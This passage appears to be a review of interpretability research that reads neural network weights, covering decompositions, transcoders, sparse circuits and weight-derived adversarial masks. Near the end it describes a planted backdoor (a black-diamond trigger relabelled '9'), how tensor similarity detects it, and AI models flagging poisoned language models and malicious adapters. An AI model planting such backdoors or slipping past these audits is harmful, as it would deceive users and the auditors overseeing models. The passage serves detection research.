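Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. This model has six heads per layer, and a subcomponent of an attention matrix covers all six, so researchers can use a decomposition to find behaviours that several heads share.

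If a layer's query and key matrices are both sums of parts, the raw strength of the link between two positions is a sum over pairs of parts:

strength = Σ (qᵢ·x) Mᵢⱼ (kⱼ·y).

Here x is the activation at the current position, y is the activation at the earlier position, and qᵢ and kⱼ are the directions that query part i and key part j read. The number Mᵢⱼ measures how well the two parts match, and it depends on the head and the distance between the positions. A researcher can remove one pair from the sum and see how the attention changes.

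In layer 1, a query part and a key part together make several heads attend to the most recent tokens. The query part is important at 96.7 percent of positions and the key part at 99.8 percent. Removing this query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had been attending to them, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. A researcher using the usual method would call head 1 the "previous-token head" because it attends most strongly to the previous token, even though the behaviour comes from a pair of parts spread over several heads.

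The same query part also combines with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Different heads use this pair to attend over different distances, and head 4 attends furthest back. The model presumably needs this information for tasks such as closing brackets.

A third behaviour involves a query part that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and two key parts that respond to words such as "it" and "there". These parts act mainly in heads 3 and 5. The query part responds strongly to "was" in both "it was" and "she was", but it is usually important only in "it was", because "she" does not activate a matching key part. Its importances show that it helps to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", whereas its activations alone would suggest that it simply detects verbs. The detection is crude, and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier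 sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a removal experiment across many texts only for the behaviour involving recent tokens. They base their accounts of the other two behaviours on the weights, the contributions of pairs to the attention scores, and examples. They also examined whether the heads that share a behaviour carry the same information. The heads mostly read from directions no more alike than random ones, which suggests that they carry different information, but the researchers describe this evidence as weak.

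### How transcoders compare

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from keeping only VPD's important parts. VPD increased the loss less at every level of sparsity they compared, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active weights.

Transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations, whereas VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one comparison, transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 and VPD by about 0.42.

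The retrained transcoders had a different weakness, in that they failed when run differently from how they were trained. When several run at once, each can receive either the original model's activations or the output of the earlier transcoders, including their errors. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on earlier transcoders' output, roughly ten times as much as with matching training. Those trained on earlier transcoders' output also failed when tested on the original activations. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on their predecessors' output learn to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the final output without making any of them a better description of its layer. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under either procedure.

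This stability is evidence in VPD's favour. However, the test was easier for VPD because its training already alters random selections of matrices, much as both procedures do.

Using an odd-one-out test like that of Cao and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. VPD's parts scored well only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which is reasonable because importances that small contribute almost nothing to the model's performance.

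When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting only those active at least once in a million tokens. The number of transcoder features in use, however, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split parts more finely just because more subcomponents are available.

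They also found that 57 percent of transcoder parts in a small decomposition had several close matches in a large one, compared with 2.7 percent of VPD parts. This evidence is weaker, because VPD's parts often have no close match in another run. Between runs that differed only in their random starting point, the best matches between VPD's parts had an average cosine of about 0.5 for the read or write direction alone and 0.28 for both together. Ordinary transcoders reached 0.81, although transcoders trained on the final predictions did slightly worse than VPD.

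VPD finds about the same number of parts in each run, but often different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than consistency. If they are right, a claim that a particular part is the model's mechanism for something needs more support than that part's appearance in a single run.

### Arrows without functions

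The diagrams for the bracket and the pronoun are attribution graphs. Each node is a subcomponent at one position, and each arrow has a number that estimates how much one subcomponent influenced another on this text. The number is the product of how sensitive the target is to a tiny change in the source, how active the source is, and how important the source is. The calculation blocks any effect that passes through a third subcomponent, so it counts only direct influence.

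Sensitivity to a tiny change can be a poor guide to the effect of removal. Suppose an attention head gives one earlier token a raw strength of 10 and ten other tokens a strength of 0. Softmax then gives that token 99.95 percent of the attention. A tiny change in its strength has hardly any effect, because its share is already almost at the maximum. Multiplying this sensitivity by the strength of 10 gives an estimated influence of about 0.005. But removing the source of that strength makes all 11 tokens equal, so the token's share falls to 9 percent. The drop is 0.91, about 200 times the estimate.

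Even if every number were accurate, we could not calculate the output from the graph, because the arrows don't show how a node combines its inputs. If arrows run from A and B to C, then C might add A and B, multiply them, or respond only when both are large. A computational graph would include the function the model uses at each node, so that one could run it on a new text without the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not produced one, and that their explanations are therefore incomplete.

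The main obstacle is the MLP. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the combined contributions of many subcomponents, so in principle each subcomponent could affect what every other one does. The researchers roughly estimated how often two subcomponents are important at the same position and act on the same neurons. Many of the strong overlaps were between subcomponents in the same group, or involved a few that overlapped with almost everything. If a better measure confirms this, one could describe the functions in small blocks. But the estimate doesn't measure how much these interactions affect the output.

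### Decomposing only what one needs

A complete decomposition takes a lot of compute, even for a small model. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described the four-layer model as the largest that anyone had fully decomposed. Their own method looks only for the parts a model needs on chosen inputs.

Running an ordinary decomposition on only a few inputs doesn't work well, because nothing constrains what the parts do on other inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also train on ordinary text, where the remainder Δ stays fully in place and performs any computation the chosen inputs don't need. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove any amount of Δ, so the small parts have to perform the computation those inputs need.

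They applied this to code in CSS, the language that styles web pages, using the same four-layer model. With about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. The original model also uses many of these parts for other languages, so removing all of them would damage more than CSS. But some are very specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing that part harms only CSS.

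Vigouroux and Sharkey studied two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", in a model with 12 layers. The method found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to either completion erased it and left other text almost unchanged. When the researchers swapped the directions that two pairs of parts write to, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is stronger evidence than removal alone, because the decomposition was trained only on removing parts, not on rewiring them. However, the researchers note that two memorised phrases are an easy case.

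The number of parts depends heavily on the chosen inputs. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 parts for the two Python phrases, but 1,708 parts of the full decomposition are active on them. The method can merge parts that are always active together on the chosen inputs, even if other texts would activate them separately. To check for missed duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for parts whose removal harms the extracted circuit but not the full model, because this pattern suggests that a substitute is hidden in Δ. They found signs of such substitutes for CSS but not for the Python phrases in the larger model.

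Sparse weight decomposition, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, scales more easily because its sparse factors only approximate the original matrices. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with such factors, the errors built up from layer to layer and the loss was 3.90. They then lowered the loss to 3.44 by adjusting the nonzero entries to predict text better. A model that they had trained with equally sparse weights from the start needed more than 100 times as much text to reach 3.45.

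The adjustment improves the predictions but weakens the connection to the original network, because the new entries no longer have to approximate the original weights. Another of their experiments separates these two goals by comparing factors fitted to the weights alone with factors fitted to the matrix's outputs on sample text. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the factors fitted to the weights reproduced that matrix with a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for those fitted to the outputs. Yet when the factors were very sparse, those fitted to the outputs predicted text better. An approximation can therefore match the weights more closely while reproducing the model's behaviour less accurately, because some errors in the weights affect directions that rarely occur in the activations.

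## Whether explanations read from weights predict new behaviour

An error in a direction that rarely occurs in the activations does little harm on ordinary text, but it may matter a lot on other inputs. To find out whether an explanation still holds on those inputs, researchers have to derive a prediction from it and test that prediction.

Correct predictions about cases that weren't used to build an explanation are better evidence for it than readability, because a search can produce readable explanations whether or not they are true. Many of Drori's pruned circuits looked sensible but failed on new prompts.

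An explanation can pass such a test and still be wrong. Suppose a network returns 2, 4 and 6 on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Both 2x and 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fit these results. On the input 4, the first rule predicts 8 and the second 14, so an output of 8 eliminates the second. But if we multiply the added term by (x − 4), we get another rule that fits all four results, and we can do the same after every new test. Networks A and B, the two small bilinear networks, are a harder case. They give the same output on every possible input, so only a prediction about what happens when we remove a unit can distinguish them. A successful prediction is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation when its serious rivals predict something else.

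### Rules for when a weight matters

The least demanding test uses new text of the same kind. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied it to single weights in July 2026. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model as an ordinary dense control.

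The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read the passages that accounted for 90 percent of the change and proposed 100 rules for when that weight matters. Each rule was a short Python function that looked at a token and its neighbours. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the best rule was that the token is "import" or "from".

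We judge a rule by two numbers, its recovery and its inverse. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If we put the weight back only where the rule applies, the loss might fall to 2.001. That undoes nine tenths of the increase, so the recovery is 0.9. If we put the weight back only where the rule does not apply, the loss might fall to 2.009. That undoes one tenth of the increase, so the inverse is 0.1. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse. Its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.9, and it passes if the score is at least 0.75.

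A rule that applies everywhere would get a perfect score but be uninformative, since it puts the weight back at every position. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore rejected rules that apply at more than half of all positions. This cap also keeps the expected score of a random rule at or below 0.5. For example, a rule that picked 40 percent of positions at random would recover about 40 percent of the effect and score about 0.4.

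They then tested the best rule for each weight on text that Gemini had not seen. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

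The last column is the strictest, since it counts a weight only if its average score over ten samples is clearly above the threshold. An earlier abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reported 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the middle column. With more samples, most of the dense models' successes disappeared. In Pythia, only 47 percent of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample, compared with 85 to 90 percent in the sparse models.

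The comparison somewhat favours sparse models because they have few weights, so each one tends to matter more, and an effect is easier to describe if it is large enough to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, but their Pythia sample contained no weights with large effects. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the absolute rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

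Some weights may also fail because the rules are too simple. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule for it scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the eight preceding tokens, the best one scored 0.83. No rule could refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase describes a person, so the true share of weights with a simple description may be higher.

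Even a perfect rule for when a weight matters doesn't specify what the weight computes. A neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Six of the input weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined matter on such verbs and raise the neuron's activation. Three others matter on verbs such as "thought" and lower it, which keeps the neuron from responding to these similar verbs. The label "speech-verb detector" omits this detail. A weight that raised the activation on "whispered" and one that lowered it could have the same rule, so we have to look at the weight's sign to tell them apart. To learn what the neuron's activation is used for, we have to follow it into the later layers.

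The rules also come from observing what happens when a weight is removed, rather than from the weight's value or connections. The new text came from the same source as the old, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would hold for other subjects or languages.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

Gao and colleagues made a riskier prediction from their bracket-counting circuit, which closes a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text, so it averages a signal that is on at every opening bracket. A later head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds it.

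An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens has one opening bracket and averages 0.1, while a nested list of 10 tokens has two and averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 20 tokens with two opening brackets also averages 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. A stray opening bracket before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, because two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, the same as a nested list.

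The model made both mistakes. Gao and colleagues confirmed the first in the full, unpruned model, where the errors on long lists closely followed the size of the averaged signal. They triggered the second by placing a code comment before a flat list. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a model that kept an exact count would be unlikely to make these particular errors, and the prompts were unlike those used to find the circuit.

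Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. The dense models may average their brackets too, but nobody had traced the circuit in them. Small language models might lose track of long lists for several reasons, and if so, the failure alone is weaker evidence for averaging. The link between the errors and the averaged signal is more specific evidence. A still better test would be to raise the signal on a long list to its usual value on a short one and see whether the errors stop.

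### Attacks computed from bilinear weights

The algebra of a bilinear layer predicts how its output will respond to an untried input. Pearce and colleagues used this to attack their classifier of handwritten digits. They computed patterns called adversarial masks from the weights, without any training and without running the network. Adding one of these masks to an image of another digit should make the network mistake it for a 3.

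Each eigenvector v of the digit 3 contributes λ(v·x)² to the score for 3. Adding v itself to an image can also raise the scores for other digits, because v may overlap with eigenvectors that support them. The researchers therefore took ten strong eigenvectors and looked for a mask m that activates only one of them. With two eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask (1, −0.75) activates only the first, since its dot product with the first is 1 and with the second is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Adding m to an image changes the chosen term from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + 1)². If v·x was 0.2, the term grows from 0.04λ to 1.44λ.

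The masks lowered the network's accuracy far more than the same pixel values in a random order, and they made the network classify more images as 3. The eigenvector for 3 looked like a 3, but the mask did not. Another network was trained without added noise, and its eigenvectors had picked up stray pixels near the edge. For this network, the researchers made a mask that changed only edge pixels used by fewer than 1 percent of the images. This mask worked too, so the stray pixels in the eigenvectors reflected a real weakness of the network.

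The algebra guarantees how the chosen term will change, but not that the network will give a wrong answer, because the mask may also affect eigenvectors outside the ten. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few eigenvectors account for most of the network's decisions. It provides no evidence about the hidden units, because two networks with the same tensor have the same masks even if they compute their outputs in different ways.

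### A planted backdoor

An attack can also come from the training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and ordinary test data won't reveal it unless the data contains the trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted one in a bilinear network that reads house numbers. In the last phase of training, they stamped a small black diamond on the upper right corner of 10 percent of the images and labelled these images "9". The network then answered "9" for 96 percent of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81 percent.

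They then tested whether comparing copies saved before and after the attack would show the change. For each similarity measure, they took the average similarity between copies from the same phase and subtracted the average between copies from different phases. A result of zero means the measure doesn't separate the phases.

Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09, which barely revealed the backdoor. Comparing the raw weights gave 0.15. Tensor similarity, which is 1 only if two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, gave 0.24, and 0.43 for the part of the tensor that produces the answer "9". Comparing outputs on stamped images gave the clearest result, 0.62, but this requires already knowing the trigger.

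The method therefore detected a change that was hardly visible in tests on clean images, and it located the change in the right output. But the task was easier than an audit would be, because the researchers had trustworthy copies from before the attack and knew that something had happened since. A high score also doesn't mean that the change is malicious. The same part of the tensor changed sharply when the researchers removed ordinary 9s from the training data. An auditor who saw the score would know that the network now treats something differently when deciding on "9", but would still have to find the black diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrated detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to the components responsible.

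### Editing one part of a language model

Anyone who understands a part of a model should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons in their decomposed language model. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", without changing how it completed other text. Replacing one token with another wouldn't work, because colons and semicolons usually aren't part of emoticons.

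They found six subcomponents in one matrix that were active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, and edited one. They kept v, the direction it reads from the input x, and replaced u, the direction it writes, with a multiple of the direction that raises the score of "o". Because v·x was negative on emoticons, they used a negative multiple. For example, if v·x is −2 and the new write direction is −3 times the direction for "o", the subcomponent adds 6 times the direction for "o". When v·x is zero, it adds nothing.

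The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon, as intended. To see how precise it was, Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. They trained LoRAs on 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" in the right places and change as little as possible elsewhere. They then measured side effects both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on text in general.

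With 10 examples, LoRA fine-tuning had fewer side effects near emoticons than the manual edit but did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on both. The manual edit might still be useful where examples are scarce, since it needed none for training, or where someone needs to know exactly what has changed.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, and they don't know how often other behaviours are so neatly separated. They also say the edit was the first technique they tried, so a better one may exist. For example, a more carefully chosen direction might cause less disturbance in the layer after the one they edited.

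The measurement favours the decomposition because the researchers measured the probability of "o" only where the chosen subcomponent was active. An emoticon that the subcomponent missed would not have counted against the edit.

The edit also tests only half of the explanation. It shows that v detects emoticons well, but it discards u, so it can't show what the subcomponent contributed before the edit. A detector found another way, such as by training a small model to recognise emoticons from the activations, might have allowed a similar edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey's experiment swapping the completions of "numpy" and "pandas" is more informative because it reused the original write directions, and the result depended on what each one did.

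### Language models that read weights as text

In all these cases, people decided what to look for in the weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and others at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could read a small network's weights as text and name the task it was trained for. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They showed Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 four networks that play simple video games, three times each, and both models named the right game in all 12 cases. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they must have used the weights.

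Naming a game is much easier than explaining how a network plays it. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had invented. Astra could usually work out where things were on the board, which a person can also see by plotting the first layer's weights as a heat map. But it mostly missed how the games worked, including which action did what, and it often named a familiar game whose rules didn't fit.

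*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar pattern with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight as text and had no tools. It recognised that a network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and noticed that the last layer separated four outputs from the other six. The four outputs were for vehicles and the six were for animals.

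Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the group of four in its new position, but it assigned the class names in CIFAR-10's usual order and misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes it tried to interpret. It mistook the car and the truck for a deer and a horse. When given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy, it described photographs of animals and labelled the output for trees "frog".

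Claude had therefore found real structure in the weights but supplied its meaning from memory. On familiar data the memory is right, so the explanation looks far better than it is. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and never asked Claude for the network's output on a specific image, which would have directly tested whether Claude could follow the computation. Working through 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be too much for any reader.

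Other work suggests that calculation is a large part of the difficulty. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse with 3,457. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a smaller language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. It succeeded only when they explicitly broke the calculation into steps. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out that in the original MIT report, Astra read small networks from the raw weights alone but used code and repeated evaluation to edit larger language models.

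The best result so far comes from an unusual network that plays the game Breakout. Astra wrote its weights directly, without training. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, in separate sessions, to turn the network into a Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network or the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also matched Astra's original design notes, in which two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

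This account of Astra's network correctly describes a mechanism and predicts behaviour in detail. But only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many are so large that the units act as switches. A network trained to play the same game uses nearly all its weights, and most of them are small. Reading Astra's network is therefore more like decompiling software than explaining a trained network.

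Claude had also written a Breakout network with smaller weights and units that don't always switch fully on or off. The programs recovered from it matched the network in every state tested, but Goworek and colleagues found that such rules are exact only for boards that can occur in a real game. This limit doesn't matter for predicting play, but it means that the network is not quite carrying out those rules.

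Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra's ability to audit models. It read the weights as text, without running any code, and identified a small language model poisoned during training in all 10 runs and one poisoned by further training afterwards in 7 of 10. It also identified a malicious adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so an auditor would not know which inputs to avoid.
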